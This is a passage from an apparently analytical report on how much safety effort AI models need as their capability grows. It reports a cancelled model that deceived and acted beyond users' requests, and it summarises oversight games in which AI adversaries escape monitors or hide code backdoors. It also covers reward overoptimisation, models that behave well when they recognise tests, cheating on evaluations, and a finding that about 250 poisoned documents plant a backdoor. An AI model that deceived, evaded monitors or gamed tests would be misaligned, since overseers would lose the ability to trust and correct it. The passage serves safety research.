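Capability alone is a poor predictor of these delays, as the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows. The model was expected to be a major improvement over September's GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human assistance, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release it. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed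 what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited perhaps a month or two longer for an upgrade. The company hasn't said how much of the work on 6.1 it could reuse.

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. It gives no average delay per model, and planned release dates aren't a reliable baseline for measuring one, because companies also postpone products for commercial and technical reasons.

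The same delay sets a developer back further when progress is faster. If a developer's capability, on some fixed scale, doubles every year, a one-month pause leaves it about 6 percent below where it would have been. If capability doubles every four months, the loss is about 16 percent. Competitors that don't pause pull ahead, which is why OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers adopt shared safety standards.

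Some employees doubt that a delay of weeks or months will be enough. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* and found that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. If the most pessimistic are right, no amount of effort with current methods would make those models acceptably safe, and release would have to wait until somebody invented better methods.

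## Do measurements of oversight and alignment show the same trends as jailbreak data?

Some of OpenAI's delays in 2026, including the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, followed signs of misalignment and were unrelated to jailbreaks. Misalignment is a fault in the model's goals, so it can arise without an attacker.

Trends in jailbreak data may not carry over to faults in a model's alignment. Capability can help a model recognise and refuse a jailbreak, but a misaligned model uses its capability to pursue the wrong goal. Developers can limit an attacker's attempts by suspending accounts, whereas a misaligned model can misbehave in any task. A jailbreak that works once in a million attempts is little use to most attackers, but an alignment fault that appears once in a million tasks would occur a thousand times a day in a system that handles a billion tasks daily.

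### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

Developers can try to catch misbehaviour by having a model they trust watch a more capable one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works depending on both models' capability, by having language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an adversary.

| Game | Adversary | Overseer | Who gains more from capability | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
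|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers and eliminates them | Villagers, who discuss and vote out a suspect | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two debaters defend opposite answers | Judge, who picks an answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a flaw in a program that still passes its tests | Inspects the program | Adversary | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Plays an AI trying to escape from a company | Plays the company's monitor | Overseer | 9.4% |

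The points are Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer is rated E_G at a game and the adversary E_H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins 9.1 percent of the time. Each model had two ratings per game, one for each role. Engels and colleagues related these to the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The 400-point gap in the table is a difference in Chatbot Arena ratings.

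The fitted curve has up to three parts. Skill is flat while a model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line with general capability, and flattens again once the model plays perfectly. All three parts appeared in a simple counting game, but the success rates in the table assume that skill keeps rising.

The success rates are also estimates from the fitted lines, not shares of games won. They allow for several steps of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, and the estimates use whatever number of steps works best. Engels and colleagues found that success generally falls as the gap widens. The figure for Debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

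The capability gap matters in jailbreaking too, but here the gap alone doesn't determine the result. Suppose that on the rising part of the curves, each point of general capability adds m_G points to the overseer's skill and m_H points to the adversary's. When the model under oversight gains x general points, the overseer must gain

(m_H / m_G) · x

to keep the same chance of winning a single step. That ratio is below 1 in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, so the overseer can improve more slowly than the model it watches. In Backdoor Code it is above 1, and the overseer has to improve faster.

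Suppose an overseer and an adversary would be evenly matched if both had the overseer's current general rating, but the adversary is 400 general points ahead. With illustrative slopes of 1 for the overseer and 0.5 for the adversary, the overseer wins 24 percent of the time. If both models then gain 400 general points, it wins 50 percent of the time. With the slopes swapped, the same gain lowers its chance of winning from 9 to 3 percent. Oversight can therefore become easier or harder when both models' general ratings rise equally, depending on the task. Howe and colleagues' offence–defence slopes, by contrast, favoured the attacker at every model size.

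The unfavourable result for Backdoor Code may be less worrying than it looks. Stronger models did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer than those from weaker models. Weak models can look robust to jailbreaks for a similar reason. The backdoors tested were often obvious to people, and real ones can be much subtler.

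All the adversaries were following instructions to deceive or escape, so the games measure how well models can do this, not how often they would try. Another language model narrated the wargames and decided who won. The ratings are therefore better evidence that slopes differ between oversight tasks than they are of the success rate a developer should expect.

### Optimising against an imperfect reward

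Training can give a model the wrong goal. In RLHF, a model may learn to produce answers that the reward model rates more highly than people would. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when further training starts to do harm.

The researchers needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the 6-billion-parameter model, treating that score as the true reward.

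They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In both cases, d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. The true reward followed

R = d · (α − β·d) for best-of-n, and

R = d · (α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning.

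The coefficient α sets how much optimisation helps at first, and β sets how fast the benefit disappears. The true reward rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising.

For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). A proxy that halves β without changing α therefore doubles both the peak reward and the distance at which it occurs. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so if the best n was 20, doubling the distance raises it to about 9,700. Gao and colleagues chose the reward formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held at n = 60,000.

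Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the true reward fell. The coefficients changed by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the reward model's parameters. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000.

The size of the model being trained had much less effect. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same distance, and the proxy overrated their answers by almost the same amount. This suggests that a larger model doesn't need a better reward model if the amount of optimisation stays the same. But Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, fivefold apart. Developers have also greatly increased the compute they spend on reinforcement learning since then, so they may need better reward models even if greater capability alone doesn't require them.

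*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with about half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to the law. The study used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of true reward and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. A developer could use such a law to estimate how much more preference data a longer training run needs, which is close to a requirement curve for one kind of safety effort. But all these studies used another model as the judge, so they don't measure errors that the judge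 shares with the reward model.

### A constant number of poisoned documents

An outsider can also plant a fault in a model through data poisoning, which means publishing documents in the hope that a developer will collect them as training data. The documents can create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears, so ordinary tests may miss it.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The main set of models was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The planted behaviour, producing gibberish after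 the trigger, was harmless.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work and 100 were not, even though the larger models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The table shows what this means for a developer that checks documents at random and recognises every poisoned one it sees. It assumes that clean documents average about 1,680 tokens, like the poisoned ones.

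| | 600M parameters | 13B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned share of tokens, with 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Total documents | 7.1 million | 155 million |
| Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one | 85,000 | 1.8 million |
| Checks to cut 250 poisoned documents to 100, on average | 4.3 million | 93 million |

At both sizes, the developer must check 1.2 percent of the data to find one poisoned document and 60 percent to remove 150. The number of checks therefore grows in proportion to the data, while the attacker's work stays constant. If poisoning had required a fixed 0.0035 percent of the documents, 85,000 checks would have been enough to find a poisoned document at either size.

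This would burden human reviewers more than automated screening. Pretraining compute grows with parameters times tokens, so it rises about 470-fold between the two models, while scanning every document with the same classifier takes only 22 times as much compute. Automated screening would thus take a shrinking share of the developer's compute. But a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of clean documents would send human reviewers about 7,100 false alarms for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger one, along with at most 250 real cases for each.

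The number of poisoned examples needed also stayed nearly constant in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on the amount of clean data. In a separate experiment with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Leading commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters and go through long training after pretraining, so the number of documents needed to corrupt one of them could be quite different.

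### Comparing alignment tests across generations

Developers report the results of alignment tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Trends are harder to establish from these results than from jailbreak results. Evaluators can run the same attacks on an old and a new model, but an alignment test often depends on a scenario that the model must find believable. Rates from two system cards are comparable only if the scenarios, the available tools and the judge stayed the same.

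Even an unchanged test can give a misleading trend if newer models more often recognise that they are being tested. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5 percent of real cases, but recognises 80 percent of test scenarios and always behaves well in those. Its measured rate would be 1 percent. A newer model that would misbehave just as often in real cases, but recognised 90 percent of the test scenarios, would score 0.5 percent and look twice as safe.

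GPT-6.1 Astra is a reason not to assume that newer models are better aligned, but one case can't establish a trend. Companies may also never publish system cards for models they decide not to release, so a series based only on released models will tend to look better than the full record.

### The growing cost of measuring capability

Evaluators also have to keep measuring capability itself, because developers need to know when a model is dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. These measurements are getting more expensive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by their time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models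 had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures a model's time horizon by first paying experienced professionals to attempt the tasks and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The roughly 1,000 runs and the checks for cheating usually take at least one to two weeks per model.

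Human attempts become the bottleneck as tasks get longer. The next table shows the estimated working time for a hypothetical set of 50 tasks with three successful attempts at each. The last column shows the time if half of all attempts fail and failures take as long as successes.

| Task length | Human hours, no failures | Human hours, half of attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 150 | 300 |
| 27 hours | 4,050 | 8,100 |
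| 270 hours | 40,500 | 81,000 |

Moving from one-hour to 27-hour tasks multiplies the human hours by 27, or by 54 if failures become common only on the longer tasks. At 1,800 working hours a year, 4,050 hours is more than two years of work for one person. If time horizons continue to double every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in a year, and evaluators will need the tasks in the last row. They can reuse the human completion times for many models, but only until the tasks become too easy.

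Evaluators often estimate how long tasks take people instead of measuring it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the human times in the November set are also mostly estimates.

This saves money but makes the results less certain. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because there were too few tasks the model couldn't do. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in the human completion times could lower the leading models' horizons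 by about 30 percent, with a possible range of 0 to 60 percent.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, horizons take more than four months to grow by a factor of 2.3, which is a long time for a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold.

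Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, the time-horizon scale would be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI models, while longer tasks become steadily harder. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller improvement in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the necessary safety effort depended on how hard tasks are for models, a plot of that effort against time horizon would look nearly flat over the first range and then turn upward, even though the relation between effort and difficulty stayed the same.

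Tasks that require judgment add work for every new model, because people have to grade the answers. According to Faisal, METR asked models to design AI evaluations that it could use in its own research, and its staff scored the results. None of the designs was good enough to use, although the best model came much closer than any had a year earlier. METR has few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve at them.

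## Can these measurements reveal the shape of the requirement curve?

To plot a requirement curve, researchers need to know three things about the same set of models: how capable each one is, how much safety effort its developer spent, and how hard it was to break. Nobody has published all three for commercial models. Most studies cover one or two, and a simple equation helps show which.

### An illustrative model

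Suppose that

log K = α·log E − β·log C − γ·log A + constant,

where K is the cost to break the model, E is the developer's safety effort, C is the model's capability and A is the strength of the attacker. The equation is only an illustration. No one has fitted it to commercial models, and the real relation may not consist of power laws.

The coefficient α sets how much resistance extra effort buys. The coefficient β sets how much easier a model is to break as it becomes more capable, if safety effort stays the same. It is negative if greater capability makes a model harder to break. The coefficient γ sets how much attackers gain from becoming stronger. The effort that keeps the cost to break at a fixed level is

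E = constant × C^(β/α) × A^(γ/α).

The shape therefore depends on the ratios β/α and γ/α. If β is 0.5, the needed effort grows with the square root of capability when α is 1, in proportion to capability when α is 0.5, and with its square when α is 0.25.

Attackers use AI models too, so A tends to rise with C. If A grows as C^δ, the exponent on capability becomes (β + γδ)/α. Suppose a model's capability has no effect on its resistance (β = 0), α and γ are both 0.5, and attackers improve in proportion to the models they attack (δ = 1). The needed effort is then proportional to capability, entirely because attackers improve.

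### What each kind of study estimates

| Evidence | What it estimates | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues, classifiers | α at each model size, and β if size stands for capability | Training recipe, which changes with size |
| Public competitions | A mixture of α and β | Each developer's safety effort |
| Panfilov and colleagues | γ for each target, in odds of success | Safety training of the targets |
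| Expert hours and dollar prices | K | Effort and capability |
| Developers' spending reports | Part of E | K |

Howe's slopes below 1 are estimates of α, with attack compute as the cost to break. They come from small classifiers with a single kind of defence, so α could be quite different for a chatbot with several layers of safeguards.

Comparisons between developers' models are harder to interpret because effort may change along with capability. If effort grows as C^η, the cost to break changes as C^(αη − β). When β and η are both zero, neither robustness nor the needed effort changes with capability. But robustness also stays constant if α and β are both 0.5 and η is 1. In that case, the needed effort grows in proportion to capability, and developers have increased their effort at the same rate. The weak correlations in the public competitions are compatible with both cases.

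Each capability-gap curve keeps the target fixed, so the curves avoid this problem on the attacker's side but can't show what happens when the target becomes more capable. Panfilov and colleagues considered giving every target the same safety training but judged that it would be prohibitively expensive and unlike real deployments.

### The closest thing to a direct estimate

Howe's experiments measured both defence compute and attack success at many model sizes, so they provide the data for a small requirement curve. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale published the analysis plan in advance and then calculated how much adversarial training each Pythia classifier needed on the spam task. The target was an attack success rate of 10 percent or less that held at the next check, with ordinary accuracy falling by no more than two points.

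All 16 training runs, two at each of eight model sizes, reached the target. The defence compute needed to reach it grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60, with a 95 percent interval from 0.42 to 0.78. The largest model had about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest and needed roughly 33 times as much defence compute. As a share of pretraining compute, this was a fall from about 0.3 to 0.03 percent. The number of training examples needed also fell, to about a twelfth, so the requirement curve rises with model size when effort is measured in compute but falls when it is measured in examples.

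The exponent of 0.60 may be too low. Howe and colleagues trained the smaller models for more rounds, against attacks that grew stronger more slowly, which probably inflated the compute used for those models. For the four smallest models, which were all trained with the same recipe, the estimated exponent was 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87. The attack also used 128 search steps at every model size. Each step takes more compute on a larger model, so the attacker's compute rose along with the defender's.

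The result also applies to only one training method. When the models trained against random strings instead, none met the target on any of four tasks, and the attack's lowest success rates were between 15 and 35 percent. A requirement curve should show the least effort any method needs, so a curve for one method can only be an upper limit.

### One pair of timings fits many curves

The best-known comparison of commercial models comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which needed roughly 40 times as long to jailbreak one model as it did another released six months earlier. The institute measured only K, and the developers haven't said how much effort went into either model, so the comparison can't show whether safety is getting easier.

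The next table assumes that the second model was four times as capable as the first, that the testers' skill didn't change, and that the cost to break is proportional to actual effort divided by needed effort. It sets the first model's effort to 1 and uses the flat, linear and exponential curves from the start of the report.

| Curve | Effort needed to keep the second model at ten minutes | Actual effort implied by the 40-fold rise | Effort needed to keep the longer time at C = 10 |
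|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Linear | 4 | 160 | 400 |
| Exponential | 8 | 320 | 20,480 |

Every row reproduces both timings exactly, but for a model ten times as capable as the first, the required effort is 512 times as high under the exponential curve as under the flat one.

Knowing how much effort the developers put into safety would not be enough to identify the curve. Suppose they disclosed that effort had risen 160-fold. That would fit the linear curve if the cost to break is proportional to effort (α = 1). It would fit the flat curve equally well if doubling effort less than doubles the cost to break (α = 0.73), and the exponential curve if doubling effort more than doubles it (α = 1.23). Telling the three apart would require measuring α by training the same model with different amounts of safety effort.

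The assumption about the testers is also doubtful. If the institute's team had become three times as fast between the two tests, an attacker whose skill had stayed the same would have found the second model about 120 times as hard to break as the first.

### Spending can differ from need

A record of what a developer spent on safety doesn't show how much was needed. Suppose three successive models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 4, and their developer spends 10, 20 and 40 units on their safety, so spending rises in a straight line with capability. The record would be the same whether every model needed 10 units or the three needed 10, 40 and 160. In the first case, the developer spent four times what was necessary on the last model, and in the second, only a quarter.

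Real spending also reflects priorities. The UK AI Security Institute says the strength of a system's safeguards depends partly on whether the company chooses to use its most advanced techniques on that system. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, concludes that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology".

Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder, discussed these choices in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted attacks in biology far better than in chemistry, although their developers presumably could have used similar methods for both. Gleave suspects that the developers never made chemistry a top priority. But the two subjects may also need different levels of protection. Biology has a fairly clear boundary between ordinary and dangerous questions, whereas much of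 the knowledge needed to make a chemical weapon is also used in legitimate manufacturing.

Some useful measures add very little to a safety budget. Gleave suggests requiring a minimum deposit for new accounts, so that attackers lose money whenever a company suspends one. If an attack used up 100 accounts and each required a $50 deposit, its cost would rise by $5,000. The developer would need almost no extra compute, though it might lose some customers.

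Other measures have drawbacks that don't show up in a compute budget. According to Gleave, when OpenAI investigated its model's break-in at Hugging Face, closed commercial models refused to help with the analysis, so the investigators had to use an open one. Wider safety margins can make a model harder to misuse but also less useful to people defending their systems.

### The capability scale changes the shape

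Panfilov and colleagues expressed test scores as logits, the logarithms of the odds of a correct answer. The next table shows a hypothetical case in which the required effort is proportional to those odds.

| Test score | Odds of a right answer | Logit | Needed effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.1 | 3 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.2 | 9 |
| 96.4% | 27 | 3.3 | 27 |

The needed effort is linear in the odds but exponential in the logit, since it triples each time the logit rises by 1.1. On the original percentage scale, the first 25 points add 2 units of effort and the last 6.4 points add 18. Depending on the scale, a researcher could truthfully describe the same set of models as showing linear growth, exponential growth or a steep rise near the top of the test.

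Some conclusions don't depend on the scale. If one model needs twice the effort of another, relabelling the axis doesn't change that. Comparing the needed effort with the developer's budget also avoids the problem, because both can use the same unit. In Canale's analysis, defence compute grew more slowly than pretraining compute, so its share shrank.

That comparison depends on how the pretraining budget grows with model size. The Pythia models were all trained on the same amount of text, so their pretraining compute was proportional to the number of parameters. Defence compute that grew as the number of parameters to the power 1.5 would have taken a growing share of that budget. If a developer instead increases the text in proportion to the parameters, pretraining compute grows with the square of the parameter count, and defence compute with the same exponent would take a shrinking share.

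### The acceptable risk changes with capability

So far, the cost to break has been held at a fixed level, but a level that is high enough for today's models may be too low for later ones. Gleave expects attackers to put in more and more work as models become more capable, because a successful attack will be worth more to them. If developers respond by requiring the cost to break to grow as C^κ, the exponent on the needed effort becomes

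(κ + β + γδ)/α.

If neither capability nor better attackers make models easier to break, β and γδ are zero. If α is also 0.5, the needed effort is flat when κ is 0, linear when κ is 0.5, and quadratic when κ is 1. No experiment on models can measure κ, because it depends on how much harm a successful attack could do, how hard people would try, and how much risk society will accept.

Developers disagree on the required level even for present models. According to Gleave, one told FAR.AI that fixing a universal jailbreak FAR.AI's testers considered severe was not on its roadmap, while another treated the same kind of output as a top priority. These two companies would draw different requirement curves from the same test results.

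The US government's restriction of Claude Fable 5 is another example of conflicting standards. Anthropic had judged the model's safeguards good enough for release, but the government disagreed and restricted the model three days after its release, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

### Smooth data can hide a later bend

Suppose the needed effort is the sum of two parts, one that grows slowly and one that starts small but grows fast:

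E = C^0.5 + 0.001·C².

Researchers who test models with capabilities from 1 to 10 would see an almost perfect power law with an exponent of 0.51. The table shows what happens if they extend the power law beyond that range.

| Capability | Actual need | Power law fitted from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.74 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| 100 | 20 | 10.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,032 | 35 |

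Within the measured range the fit is off by no more than about 1 percent, but at a capability of 1,000 it is too low by a factor of 30. Canale proves that a fit to smaller models always gives too low a forecast for larger ones when the total is a sum of power laws with different exponents. This happens because the fastest-growing part makes up more of the total as capability grows. The forecast can be too high instead if some parts level off or disappear.

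Undetected risks make the problem worse because they don't appear in the data. In a toy model that Canale built to illustrate this, a fit to the detected failures gives an exponent 0.39 below the true long-run value. Undetected failures account for 0.15 of that gap, and the bend in the curve accounts for the rest.

Forecasts can vary widely even if the curve has no bend. A model with a trillion parameters would be almost 400 times as large as the biggest in Canale's reanalysis. It would need about 12 times as much defence compute as that model if the exponent is 0.42, and about 100 times as much if it is 0.78. Both exponents are within the 95 percent interval.

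### Gleave's optimism and Davies's caution

The measurements constrain the curve so loosely that experts can draw different conclusions from similar results. For most of a decade working on adversarial robustness, Gleave doubted that anyone would solve the problem, but by 2026 that had changed. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that, with the right technologies, defenders now seem to have the advantage in stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over several turns.

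On the *AI Security Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 combinations of attacks. Gleave also reports that FAR.AI's own experts now need on the order of weeks to find a universal jailbreak for models like these. Once a developer discovers a jailbreak, it can retrain the separate monitoring models quickly and cheaply, so the attacker's work may soon be wasted.

Getting useful help with a weapon also requires more of an attacker than fooling an image classifier, which only takes changing the label it outputs. The attacker has to keep the model cooperating through thousands of tokens while other systems monitor the conversation. Gleave finds that even a jailbroken model usually mentions the harmful purpose in its reasoning, where a monitor can detect it.

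How much protection the layers add depends on whether they fail on the same attacks. If three independent layers each stop 90 percent of attacks, one attack in 1,000 gets through. But if an attack that beats the first layer has a 50 percent chance of beating each of the others, one in 40 gets through. According to the interview's summary, probes may share the main model's mistakes because they read its internal signals.

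Davies was more cautious in December 2025, saying the field was "a long way from cracking it". His view rests on two years of attacks by the UK institute (AISI) team on real systems, including ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. The team had broken every model it tried, despite better defences. In February 2026, AISI automated the search for universal jailbreaks.

Later tests support parts of both views. The leaderboard left out adaptive attacks, and the UK institute still broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards within hours. Gleave, too, says that well-resourced attackers can still break every model and that major jailbreaks remain in cybersecurity. He adds that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak an open-weight model.

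The two experts are mostly answering different questions. Gleave asks whether investment can make misuse too difficult for most attackers, which depends largely on α. Davies asks whether a dedicated attacker can still get through, which depends on the level of K and how quickly A rises. Suppose α is 1, each generation of models gets ten times as much safety effort as the last, and better attacks cut the difficulty of breaking a model by a factor of three each generation. Each generation would then be 3.3 times as hard to break as the last, consistent with Gleave's optimism, but skilled attackers could still break every model, as Davies reports. The safety effort needed to keep models equally hard to break would triple each generation.

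### A study that could identify the curve

To separate the coefficients, researchers would have to vary capability, safety effort and attacker strength independently. They could take base models of several sizes from one family and give copies of each different amounts of the same safety training. The next table shows made-up costs for a single attacker to break each model.

| | Effort 1 | Effort 10 | Effort 100 |
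|---|---|---|---|
| Capability 1 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Capability 10 | $32 | $316 | $3,160 |
| Capability 100 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |

Here α, measured across a row, is 1, and β, measured down a column, is 0.5. If the required cost stays at $1,000, the requirement curve is a contour line through the table. The developer needs 10, 32 and 100 units of effort in successive rows, so the required effort grows with the square root of capability. If the required cost instead rises tenfold with each row, from $1,000 to $100,000, the developer needs 10, 316 and 10,000 units. People who disagree about acceptable risk can therefore use the same experiment.

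Canale's protocol for such a study requires at least five model sizes spanning a hundredfold range, all trained with the same data and recipe. A model passes only if it meets the safety target without losing too much capability or refusing too many harmless requests. Otherwise, a model that refused everything would count as a success. The attacks used for testing must also differ from those used in training.

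The study needs one fixed attacker, to show how resistance changes with the target alone, and another that grows with the target, such as a model of the same size from the same family. The difference between the two results shows how much of the added requirement comes from better attackers. The study should also use several attack strategies, because AISI reported in November 2026 that the choice of strategy can make tests of monitoring systems misleading.

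Developers or researchers would also have to disclose all the compute each safety recipe uses, including for searching for training attacks and running monitors. Capability scores also need to be checked for cheating, which AISI found in all of its cyber capability evaluations, because a model that cheats appears more capable than it is.

With five sizes, five levels of effort and three repeats, researchers would train 75 models and test each against both attackers. The hardest part would be getting precise enough results. To estimate the exponent to within 0.1 using five sizes over a hundredfold range, they would need to estimate the required effort at each size to within about 11 percent. By comparison, individual results in the reanalysis of Howe's data typically differed from the fitted line by a factor of about 1.8.

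Canale tried a reduced version on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same recipe at every size. It measured how much training was needed to correct faults in the models' answers, with no attacker involved.

| Fault corrected | Exponent of needed compute | Implied change from 0.5B to 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers | −0.05 | Falls by about a fifth |
| Stating risky aims, such as seeking power | 0.48 | 11-fold rise |
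| Agreeing with the user's stated views | 0.89, too uncertain to classify | 83-fold rise |

The exponents for false answers and risky aims also don't capture a bend in the curve, because the requirement grew faster among the larger models. In a fourth test, Canale planted a backdoor in chat-trained versions with up to 14 billion parameters. Training removed it within 128 to 256 examples when the defender knew the trigger, but it survived at four of the five sizes when the defender didn't.

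Each risk therefore seems to have its own requirement curve, and an average could be misleading. If the costs of the corrections are additive, the fastest-growing cost eventually makes up most of the total. The pilot used multiple-choice questions and trained only small additions to the models, so its exponents may not hold for full safety training or free conversation.

A larger study could be affordable. Researchers can start from open base models if they only want to vary later training. Varying the pretraining data, for example by filtering out dangerous material, requires training new models from scratch. Gleave estimates that a near-replica of Nvidia's small Nemotron Nano model would cost about $100,000, and one with 120 billion parameters about $2 million. Training both sizes at three levels of filtering would therefore cost about $6.3 million.

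Only the leading developers could extend the study to their most capable models, and they would have to train some of those models with deliberately weak safeguards. These would be the most dangerous models in the study, so the developers would have to test them in strict isolation or leave that part of the table empty.
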